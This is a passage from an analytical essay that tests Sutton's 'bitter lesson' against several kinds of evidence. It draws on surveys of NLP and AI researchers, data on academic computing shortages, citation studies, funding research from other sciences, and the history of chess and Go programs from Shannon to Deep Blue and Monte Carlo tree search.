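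### Misjudging one's colleagues

Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling. They guessed that 47% would agree with the scaling statement, but only 17% did, the largest gap in the survey. Another question asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. Respondents expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer, but better formulation of problems and tasks came first with 33%.

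Guessing may explain part of this gap. People who don't know the answer tend to choose a number near the middle, so when the true figure is extreme, the average guess is closer to 50%. That could account for some of the error on scaling, where guesses were too high, and on benchmarks, where they were too low. It can't account for the error on the statements about built-in knowledge, where the true figures were almost exactly 50% and the average guesses were about a third.

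The survey may also have attracted people who were unhappy with scaling. Only one in twenty eligible authors answered, so a modest difference in willingness to respond could change the results considerably, and the guesses would then be more accurate than they appear. But Gururaja and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. Many interviewees described others as valuing scale, while few valued it highly as a research contribution themselves.

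Such a mismatch can arise when people infer beliefs from publications. If colleagues write papers about large models because those papers are quick and safe, an observer will conclude that they believe in large models. This mistake can then affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dislike it. In 2022, a student who wanted to use linguistic structure would have overestimated the opposition to it. Sutton describes a field whose habits favoured built-in knowledge, but by the time of this survey, NLP researchers seem to have perceived pressure against it.

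These opinions predate ChatGPT, and researchers have changed what they do since. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers about foundation models rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. General language models have also taken over many practical tasks for which researchers once designed grammatical structure. This counts against the view that such structure is necessary, but can't refute it, because one important problem that general models fail to solve would be enough to make the view true. It is therefore as hard to disprove as Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective.

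### Opinion in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of the wider AI community as part of its presidential panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can do. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with forecasts from the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Some in industry were also sceptical. Yann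 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

Respondents also estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. Symbolic techniques work on explicit statements or structures according to defined rules, as a theorem prover does. AAAI reports that 61.8% of those who answered said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The Decoder summarised this as the view of over 60% of researchers, but only slightly more than 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning, so the 61.8% amounts to about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. Most of those who answered also said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, and people who study reasoning may well think more highly of symbolic methods than their colleagues do.

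It is also unclear what it means for half of a system to be symbolic. The respondents might have been thinking of the amount of code, the share of computation or the importance of the parts. A symbolic part is also not necessarily built in by hand. A chess program's search is symbolic, for example, and Sutton favours search. In the same set of questions, 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves a search process. So someone who answered 50% could want experts to write down rules about the world, or could want a learned model to search over possible proofs.

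Language models have improved a great deal at mathematics and programming since March 2025. The methods behind them have also changed, so "current approaches" no longer means quite what it meant to the respondents. The field has no agreed test for AGI, so it is hard to judge whether their answers were right. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers, after several years of success with large models, did not believe more computation alone would be enough for AGI.

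### Few computers as a rival explanation

Most respondents in both surveys worked at universities, and most universities can't afford to train large models, which may partly explain the respondents' opinions about scaling. In the 2022 survey, people who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). This was the strongest correlation Michael and colleagues found between questions from different parts of the survey.

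Researchers without enough computers, like the doctoral student on a fixed budget, would have reason to build in human knowledge even if they were patient. Sutton treats it as a mistake to assume that computation is fixed, but for many researchers the assumption may be fairly accurate.

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computers available to them. The typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower, and some waited two or three days to use them. Most said they would run experiments that needed more computation if they had the hardware. The sample was small, and recruiting through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups may have attracted people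 with complaints.

Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more recent and larger survey of 229 first authors of foundation-model papers. The respondents' projects took a median of 123 days, and the papers the team examined used a median of four GPUs. If prices kept falling at the recent rate, a group on a fixed budget could buy about 14% more computation after 123 days. A researcher can ignore that increase when planning a project without much error, but it may matter more when she plans a career.

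Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 NLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. The median peak capability of the reported hardware rose from 91 to 1,248 trillion operations a second, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the crossover in the chess model comes after almost nine years, compared with under three at the frontier's rate. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more. These figures don't include how long the machines ran, and they exclude papers that didn't report their hardware, which were still about half of the papers in 2025. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper listed and 15% had used fewer.

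Meanwhile, companies have moved ahead of universities in building AI models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 notable models. Of those that used the most computation for their time, academic groups built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, had already found that large firms and the top 50 universities increased their presence at major AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. By 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

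### What researchers do without enough computers

The shortage of computing power affects what academics study, but it is much less clear that it makes them build in knowledge. Between 70% and 80% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their GPUs to fine-tune existing models, run them or train small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics had moved towards topics that need less computation, and towards models that companies had trained and released. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

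A group with four GPUs can respond to the shortage in at least three ways. It can build in human knowledge to make up for the missing computation, borrow a model that somebody else has trained, or work on a different question. The studies mostly record the second and third. None of them measured how much human knowledge the systems contained, so the first may also be common. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' comparison of topics, in which papers on syntax and discourse structure reported less powerful hardware than papers on language-model agents or code. Researchers with few computers may have turned to linguistic knowledge, or researchers who liked linguistics may never have needed many computers. A paper about syntax may well also use a general model rather than one with linguistic knowledge built in.

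Speech researchers in the 1980s could not download a model that a company had spent millions of dollars training, because no such models existed. As Battaglia and colleagues suggest, hand-written knowledge may have been their only affordable substitute for computation. The lack of computers may therefore explain more of Sutton's older examples than of present-day research.

Researchers' interests could also determine their access to computers. Besiroglu and colleagues list limited funding and scarce engineering expertise among the causes of the divide between academia and industry, but add that academic research is more varied and does not always need large machines. Companies may prefer problems that computation can solve. Researchers who like scaling then have a good reason to move to industry, and those who stay at universities will seem to hold their opinions because they lack computers.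 The 2022 survey shows the sort of difference this could produce. Asked whether NLP should draw more on fields such as linguistics and cognitive science, 85% of academics agreed, compared with 68% of people in industry. Since a large majority agreed even in industry, where access to computers is better, scarcity can hardly be the only reason for wanting outside knowledge.

Researchers might still feel short of computers if they had more hardware. The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed at large technology companies felt short of them too, and one said that machine learning "expands to fit the available compute." If nearly everyone feels constrained, that feeling can't explain why some people build in knowledge and others don't.

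Time horizons and scarcity also affect each other, because a researcher who can wait can sometimes use cheaper machines. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on the kind of hardware that universities own. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated to a full run. Four top-end GPUs costing $130,000 would need 8 days, and two older ones costing $4,000 would need 108. Better software settings cut the time on four mid-range data-centre GPUs from 41 days to 18. Someone with a conference deadline in two months can't use the $4,000 machine, and may think she is short of computers when she is equally short of time. For larger models, waiting is no longer practical. Four of the older GPUs would take almost five years, most of a doctorate, to train a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters.

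### Stated reasons and actual causes

A student who adds grammar rules to a translation system might have several reasons: her deadline is two months away, she has four GPUs, her supervisor built his career on grammar, and she enjoys the subject. She could honestly give any of these, but she may not know which would have been enough on its own, and an interviewer won't find out by asking her.

The available accounts are less direct than hers would be. When the interviewees criticised the hunt for another 2%, they were often describing the typical paper or student. People may see impatience in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, or call a project impatient because they dislike it. Senior researchers who recalled the 1990s already knew which methods had won, which makes it easy to remember the losing side as short-sighted and the winning side as bold, although both may have been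 guessing.

Identifying the cause would require cases where one of the pressures changed and the others stayed the same. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents mentioned a plan to give Swiss universities shared access to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppose a Swiss group gained access to the chips while its grants, deadlines and staff stayed the same. If it then stopped building knowledge into its systems while similar groups elsewhere continued, it had probably been doing so because it lacked computers. If it continued too, its members' time horizons, tastes or beliefs about the problem would be the more likely explanation.

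## What publication and funding records show

Researchers can misremember why they chose a method, but the papers they published are on record. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, used that record to ask whether computer vision has moved in the direction Sutton recommends. They drew a random sample of about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading conference in the field. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each title and abstract and gave the paper a score from 0 to 10 on five questions:

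- **Learning over engineering:** does the method learn from data, or rely on features and rules that people designed?
- **Search over heuristics:** does it use search and optimisation, or hand-made rules of thumb?
- **Scalability:** does it keep improving with more computation?
- **Generality:** is it flexible, or built around detailed knowledge of one domain?
- **Fundamental principles:** does it rest on mathematics and computation, or imitate human thought and biology?

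Average scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, while the average for search stayed roughly flat. The rise is unsurprising, since neural networks became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012. It is less obvious whether the papers that agreed with Sutton did better than the others.

### Citations and agreement with Sutton

Yousefi and Collins looked up each paper's citation count in July 2024. For each year's papers, they fitted a separate line that predicts the logarithm of that count from the paper's total score out of 50. Separate lines matter because older papers have had longer to collect citations. The logarithm keeps a few very popular papers from dominating the result.

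| Year of publication | Variation in citations explained by the score | Change in citations per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2014 | 0–5% | 0 to +9% |
| 2015 | 17% | +15% |
| 2016 | 13% | +14% |
| 2017 | 13% | +20% |
| 2018–2020 | 2–7% | +6 to +10% |
| 2021 | 0.2% | −2% (consistent with chance) |
| 2022–2024 | 6–9% | +10 to +14% |

Yousefi and Collins conclude that agreement with Sutton became a better predictor of citations over time. They write that the agreement score explained more than 15% of the variation in citations in some later years, but 2015 is the only year above that level. The figures look more like a peak followed by a partial decline. One possible reason is that only some vision papers used deep neural networks in 2015, and later researchers mostly built on those papers. Once nearly all papers used these networks, the score could no longer separate those that did from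 those that did not. If so, the study mainly records one technology taking over, whatever the reason for its success.

Papers from before 2015 that agreed with Sutton have about as many citations as other papers from that period. This doesn't show that the field never discouraged general methods, because citation totals don't show when the citations arrived. A 2008 paper that researchers ignored for six years and then rediscovered could have the same total in 2024 as one that was popular at once, even though its author would have had few citations to show a grant committee in 2010.

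The results for the separate questions are hard to interpret. With the other four scores held equal, an extra point for learning over engineering was associated with 86% more citations in 2022 and 46% fewer in 2024. Vision researchers are unlikely to have turned against learning in two years. The five scores tend to rise and fall together, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects, as Yousefi and Collins warn. In 2024, an extra point for scalability was associated with more than double the expected citations, and a higher total score was still associated with more citations. The 2024 papers also had very little time to be cited, because the conference took place only a month before the count.

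### Problems with the scores

No human rated any of the papers, so nobody knows how accurate the scores are. The three models agreed moderately well on four of the questions, with intraclass correlations between 0.57 and 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.18 on fundamental principles, yet that score counts as much as the others in the total. The models may also share mistakes, since their developers trained them on much of the same text.

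The question about search has a more basic problem, which is that its instructions list gradient descent as an example of search. Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters, and Sutton would call it learning. In the example that Yousefi and Collins print, a model scores the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, 8 out of 10 for search. The explanation given with the score is that the Transformer's attention mechanism "can be considered a form of search over heuristics". The flat line is therefore poor evidence that vision researchers neglected the kind of search a chess program does.

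Fame may also have raised some papers' scores. The models' instructions began with Sutton's thesis that general methods are the most effective in the long run, so a model might score a paper higher if its training data described the paper as a landmark. The link between scores and citations would then be partly circular. The 2024 papers allow a rough check, because most were too new for their reputations to appear in the training data. The score still explained 9% of the variation in that year, so fame is probably not the whole explanation.

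Finally, an abstract contains what the authors want to advertise. By 2020 they had good reason to mention that a method scales, but little reason to mention the image sizes and other settings they had chosen by hand. Hessel and colleagues found a lot of built-in knowledge in such settings. Human raters who read whole papers, with names and dates removed, might find a smaller change than the models did.

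### Researchers who kept to familiar work

The long-run loss in the chess model depends on researchers failing to switch methods in time. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) examines how machine-learning researchers handled such a switch. Bao, Lu and Li followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, a similar conference, between 2003 and 2012, and collected their papers at those conferences up to 2022. They scored each person's persistence from 0 to 100 for each year, using a language-processing model to compare the meaning of the person's new titles and abstracts with their earlier ones. The average score was about 41.

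Staying close to earlier work was associated with publishing more papers throughout the period. After 2013, when deep learning began to spread, it was also associated with fewer citations. A score for closeness to earlier work that was 10 points higher corresponded to about 0.28 more papers a year, but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. The drop in citations was near zero until 2015 and then grew, while the increase in papers was immediate. Researchers who had published the most in the previous year were the least likely to change direction.

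This is fairly close to what Sutton describes, though the researchers involved may have been acting rationally. Bao and colleagues point out that those with the highest output had the most to lose by retraining. But the citation penalty is small, and Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that persistence caused it. When they matched 926 persistent researchers with 926 similar but more flexible ones, the difference in citation rank was about one percentile point and could have been due to chance. About a fifth of the penalty in the main analysis came from topics going out of fashion.

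Persistence is also different from building in human knowledge. Many of the methods that deep learning displaced at these conferences were statistical and also learned from data. Someone who kept working on neural networks from 2003 onward would count as persistent, and probably did very well. The study supports Sutton's point that people find it hard to leave an approach they have invested in, but it can't show that the approach was usually based on human knowledge.

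### Short horizons in other sciences

The best evidence on whether short horizons make researchers cautious comes from outside AI, mostly from biology and chemistry, where large records of grants and papers go back decades.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared how research changed over time for two groups of life scientists with similar records. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the other by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. HHMI tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. The NIH reviews its grantees more often, expects results they have specified in advance, and is less forgiving of failure when they apply for renewal. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much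 higher rate, and their research moved further into new areas.

The main doubt about the study is that HHMI's selectors, who choose people they expect to do exceptional work, may notice promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The two funders also differ in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effects of more freedom or more tolerance of failure. Still, it comes closer to a test of incentives than anything in the AI literature discussed so far, because it compares similar people under different funding rules.

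A researcher with a short grant also has to worry about how soon others will notice her work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tracked 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 across all scientific fields, and summarised their research for VoxEU. They called a paper novel if its references combined two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to journals from distant fields. Only 11% of papers were novel by this definition. They classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

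Wang and his co-authors found that, over 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in its field and year than a comparable paper with no new combinations. If the ordinary paper's chance is 1%, the novel paper's is about 1.4%. But when they counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%. Highly novel papers pulled ahead from the fourth year, just after an average NSF grant ends. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years, longer than most doctorates. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers) 18% lower.

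The delay may begin before publication. Information Matters (2022) describes a study of about 700,000 publications in which more novel manuscripts took longer to be accepted after submission. Evidence on how reviewers treat novelty is mixed. Bao and colleagues cite research in which journal reviewers and editors favoured novel manuscripts, but grant panels gave novel proposals lower marks.

A new pair of journals in a paper's references is only a rough sign of a new idea. It is an even rougher guide to Sutton's argument, because a paper can use a general method without citing a new pair of journals. Someone who trains a familiar network on ten times as much data may cite the same papers as everybody else. Machine learning also moves faster than most sciences, so a four-year delay in the 2001 data might be shorter there.

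### The odds on a risky project

A cautious strategy can make sense even for a patient researcher if risky projects fail often enough. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, estimated those odds in biomedical chemistry. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research, and treated two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same paper. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated one already in the literature, 12.4% newly linked known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

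The riskier papers did better on average, at least among those that were published.

| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | – |
| At least one new link | 11.00 | 76% of the safe project's rate |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the safe project's rate |

Suppose four in five safe projects lead to a publication. A project on a new link then has to succeed about 61% of the time to earn as many citations on average, and a project on a new chemical about 52%. Foster and colleagues consider it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, which would make safe projects the better choice for maximising citations. They could not check this, because failed projects usually leave no paper. Their data also contain some false links, since two chemicals can appear in one abstract without having much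 to do with each other.

They found that scientists still took more risks than this calculation would justify. Prize winners and the most cited papers introduced new chemicals and new links more often than average, so some scientists may gamble in the hope of exceptional recognition. The mix of safe and risky work hardly changed over the period, although the number of unexplored links rose from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Many of the unexplored links would be worthless, but the stable mix suggests that scientists were responding to something other than the available opportunities.

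Researchers might also avoid slow projects because a rival could publish first. Stein (2021) measured how losing such a race affects scientists in structural biology, using a shared database of protein structures to identify teams pursuing the same result. Teams that lost were only 2.5% less likely to publish. They were 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and their papers received 20% fewer citations, but the effects on their careers were modest. If AI is similar, a researcher who spends longer on a general method risks less than she may fear.

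In AI, it is unclear which choice is safe, since several of the language researchers interviewed in 2022 and 2023 considered scaling the reliable approach. A funder that gave AI researchers more time might therefore have encouraged work on neural networks in 1995 and on alternatives to them in 2022.

### How machine-learning papers win acceptance

The same interviewees described pressure to beat the best published score by a couple of per cent. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) suggest how the review system could produce that pressure. Because machine-learning conferences typically review a paper in a single round, a reviewer who sees strong numbers and a weak explanation can't ask for revisions and check them. If she rejects the paper, it may be submitted elsewhere with the same faults, so she may decide that accepting it is the best option.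 Lipton and Steinhardt label this as speculation. They wrote their critique as insiders and chose their own examples, and they don't measure how much a better score improves a paper's chances of acceptance.

They also write that reviewers place a high value on technical novelty, which gives researchers a motive besides impatience for building in human knowledge. If the chess researcher runs her learning program on ten times as many processors, she may get a much stronger program but have little that a reviewer would call new. If she adds a component based on the grandmaster's advice, she has a new idea to explain and name. She would have this motive even with unlimited computation and a permanent job. But an elaborate general-purpose network would impress the reviewer just as well, so valuing novelty favours complexity more clearly than it favours human knowledge.

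This can distort the evidence about what works. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study by Melis and colleagues, who retested a series of improvements in language modelling that earlier papers had attributed to new network designs. The gains came largely from better hyperparameter tuning, which means trying many combinations of settings and keeping the best. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Tuning is a form of search that uses computation, so researchers had credited human ingenuity with what was mostly the result of computation.

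These designs were not necessarily based on knowledge of language, but the same mistake could easily make built-in knowledge look more useful than it is. An ablation would expose the mistake, and Lipton and Steinhardt complain that too many papers lack one. The winning side of Sutton's story has this fault too. They note that the 2012 paper that began the turn to neural networks in vision combined several techniques without ablations, and that some of them later proved unnecessary. They add that the experiments were so expensive, and the results so good, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it.

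Interviewees in language research blamed inexperienced reviewing on their field's rapid growth, and other parts of AI have grown quickly too. ICLR, a conference founded for deep learning, received 490 submissions for 2017 and 1,013 for 2018, according to Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics. Its acceptance rate fell from 40% to 33%. Yousefi and Collins counted 353 papers published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2005 and 2,716 in 2024. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to insist on a new architecture, and that overworked reviewers reward formulaic papers.

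A study could test these suspicions using ICLR's public reviews, which include those of rejected papers. It could compare the reviews of papers of similar quality with and without a record score. It could then check whether reviewers prefer a paper that adds knowledge of the task to one that gets the same score by scaling up an existing method.

### From incentives to the choice of method

For short horizons to explain why researchers build in knowledge, several things have to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

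| Link in the explanation | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, short-term funding makes scientists explore less | Azoulay and colleagues | Shown in the life sciences, with some doubt about selection |
| Familiar work pays off sooner | Wang and co-authors; Bao and colleagues | Shown as a correlation, including in machine learning |
| Better benchmark scores get papers accepted | Lipton and Steinhardt; interviews | Plausible testimony, but not measured |
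| Built-in knowledge is the quickest way to a better score | None of these records | Inferred, and dependent on the date and the task |
| Researchers choose built-in knowledge for this reason | None of these records | Inferred |

The last two links are specific to Sutton's claim. The others would hold equally well in a field where the familiar and quickly rewarded method was a general one, and computer vision seems to have become such a field. The vision papers from 2015 to 2017 that agreed most with Sutton later received more citations. Even before Sutton published his advice, a researcher who cared only about her next grant would have had good reason to use general methods.

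## Chess and Go

Search gave chess programmers a general method that produced results quickly, decades before computer-vision researchers had one. Most people who wrote competitive chess programs had adopted it long before massive search won in 1997, though Sutton wrote that the victory dismayed "the majority of computer-chess researchers". Search won with the help of a good deal of human knowledge.

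### Shannon's two strategies

The mathematician Claude Shannon described both approaches in 1950, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. His program searches a tree of moves and replies using minimax, a rule under which the computer always picks the move with the highest score and the opponent is assumed to pick the one with the lowest. No computer can search every line to the end of the game, so the program stops partway and estimates who is ahead, for instance by counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen.

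Shannon distinguished between Type A chess programs, which examine every legal move to a fixed depth, and Type B programs, which examine only the plausible moves but follow them further. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Shannon preferred Type B, which is closer to how people play, and expected Type A to be slow and weak. The number of possible positions seemed to support his expectation. With 38 legal moves in a typical position, a Type A program must examine about 2 million positions after four plies (a ply is one move by one player) and 3 billion after six.

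A Type B program needs knowledge of chess to tell which moves are plausible, and early ones sometimes discarded good moves. A Type A program can't miss anything within its search depth. It also needed much less computation once programmers adopted alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that doesn't change which move the program chooses. If one reply to a move wins the computer's queen for nothing, the program can reject the move without looking at the other replies. Hsu (1999) says in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that this lets a program search roughly twice as deep if it tends to examine the best moves first.

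Accounts differ on when programmers gave up Type B. In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, put it at about 1969. Ensmenger puts it a little later, after a Type A program called Chess 4.0 won a computer championship in the early 1970s. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the record of a conference panel, reports that Type A had been so successful that little else had been tried. McCarthy was one of the disappointed researchers Sutton's essay describes, but their side had lost the argument among chess programmers some 20 years before Deep Blue's victory.

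### What another ply is worth

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, measured the benefit of searching deeper. In the early 1980s he played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in the number of plies they searched.

| Plies searched | Rating | Gain from the last ply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | – |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 |
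| 7 | 2031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 |

A player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them. All six versions had the same chess knowledge, so the gain of almost 1,100 points came from computation alone. Hsu writes that searching four more plies in Deep Blue meant examining about a thousand times as many positions. At that rate, each extra ply takes 5.6 times as much computation, and the five extra plies take about 5,600 times as much.

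The gain from each extra ply shrank with depth but did not disappear. Thompson's method probably exaggerates the gain, because the deeper copy of the program searches everything its opponent searches and more. Even so, a programmer who doubled Belle's speed could expect to gain about 50 to 130 rating points without learning anything new about chess. If processor speeds doubled every 18 months, the programmer could add a ply in less than four years just by buying new computers.

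Some human ideas were worth far more than that. A program that stops at a fixed depth may stop halfway through an exchange, for example after its queen takes a pawn but before the opponent takes the queen. Quiescence search avoids this mistake by following captures until the position is calm. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually required examining two to four times as many positions, whereas four more plies could require a thousand times as many. The idea was therefore worth roughly a 250-fold increase in speed. Faster computers did not make it obsolete, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997.

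### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, originally wanted to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. Belle searched about 160,000 positions a second, and the 480 chips in the 1997 Deep Blue could sustain about 200 million, more than a thousand times as many. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies ahead in ordinary lines and up to 40 in forcing ones.

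Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, were level after four games of their first match, in 1996. Kasparov then identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu blamed gaps in its knowledge of chess. For the rematch, his team decided to put as much knowledge as possible on the chip and to treat speed as secondary. They believed that more work on the software could make the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Judging by Belle's gain from its ninth ply, they gave up about 50 to 100 rating points.

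Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the finished machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of their weights by hand. Grandmasters helped tune it and prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions. The team continued to add human judgment during the 1997 match by adjusting the weights in software between games.

The chips also avoided the conflict between knowledge and computation that Sutton describes. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the work a chip did for one position. The chip needed about 10 clock cycles, because its circuits checked many features at once. Adding knowledge took design time and used space on the chip, but it hardly slowed the search.

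Nobody can say how much those features contributed to the victory. Finding out would require comparing the full machine with one that only counted pieces, on the same hardware, and IBM took Deep Blue apart soon after the match. Deep Blue is good evidence that beating Kasparov in 1997 required massive search, since no program with much less search came close. It is not good evidence that search made knowledge unnecessary, because its builders believed the machine needed both.

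Their experience also contradicts Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Hsu told the 1991 panel that capable chess experts had revised the evaluation function of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, several times without much improvement, and had occasionally made the machine play worse. He proposed that experts only choose the features that matter, such as isolated pawns, and that statistical analysis of good games largely determine how much each one counts. This was a step towards learning, although people still chose the features.

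### Tournaments and short-term incentives

Chess programmers had unusually clear short-term incentives. Ensmenger describes how ratings, tournaments and prizes rewarded steady improvement in play. The Fredkin Prize, established in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. A computer world championship also took place every three years from 1974, according to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search*. Minimax suited these contests because it was easy to program, hard to break and played better on every new computer. Easily measured progress was especially valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding.

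Several insiders thought this had done the field serious harm. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) complained of "engineering passing as science" and of effort wasted on short-term gains. Donskoy had worked on Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first computer chess world championship. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would be if researchers had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing. He blamed the fixation on tournaments for the loss of ideas that AI would need for harder problems. These included analysing separate parts of a position before considering how they interact, and remembering why a move had failed in a similar position instead of rejecting the same move millions of times.

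On the 1991 panel, Schaeffer explained the incentive more precisely. Faster programs played better, so a programmer who made a move generator 10% faster would soon see a benefit, while a program that learned chess would take years. The short-term project was therefore to speed up the search, a general method. This is the opposite of Sutton's account, in which impatient researchers turn to human knowledge.

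The long-term project that Schaeffer thought the field was neglecting was learning, not a hand-written theory of chess. Learning, like search, is a general method that Sutton recommends. Impatient researchers may well have delayed learning in chess, but they did so by favouring search, which already worked. In terms of the crossover model, search had passed Type B programs by the 1970s, while learning was still far behind search.

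The delay may not have mattered much. When AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, it used thousands of specialised processors that nobody had in 1991. Levinson's own program, Morph, learned patterns from its games and looked only one ply ahead, but on the computers of the time it was too weak to challenge Deep Thought. Marsland also defended the competitions, arguing that 20 years of championships had been a series of experiments that identified which methods worked. Schaeffer's mistaken forecast gives this argument some support. He expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion for a long time, even on much faster machines, but Deep Blue beat the champion six years later.

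Programmers' incentive to add computation rather than chess knowledge depended heavily on tournament rules, as McCarthy's proposed remedy shows. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) called for new kinds of competition that would be more useful to AI. McCarthy later wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, for example to one second per move on a single model of computer. Under such a limit, a programmer who wanted to win the next year's tournament could no longer search extra plies by adding computing power and would have had to look for better ideas, including better chess knowledge.

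### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go was much less suited to this kind of search. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points and try to surround territory. A position can have up to 361 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, so one move by each player can produce about 130,000 positions. There is also no quick way to score them. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but counting stones in Go can mislead because a large group may be impossible to save from capture.

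For decades, programmers therefore built players' knowledge into their programs as libraries of local patterns, standard corner sequences and rules for judging whether a group could survive. The programs usually also ran small searches to check whether a particular group could be captured. Progress was slow. In 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave the leading program, Many Faces of Go, a 29-stone head start and still won. Sutton's description of the early work is largely right about Go.

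What changed this was a new kind of search. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by playing games from it to the end. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree.
2. Add a new position to the tree.
3. Play the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves.
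4. Record the result for every position along the path.

The program has to decide how often to revisit moves that have done well and how often to try neglected ones. In a version that Kocsis and Szepesvári published the same year, it picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w the number of those games it won, N the number of visits to the position, and c a constant. The first term favours moves with a good record. The second favours moves that the program has seldom tried, and shrinks as it tries them. After thousands of games the search concentrates on the better moves, without an expert having to say which those are.

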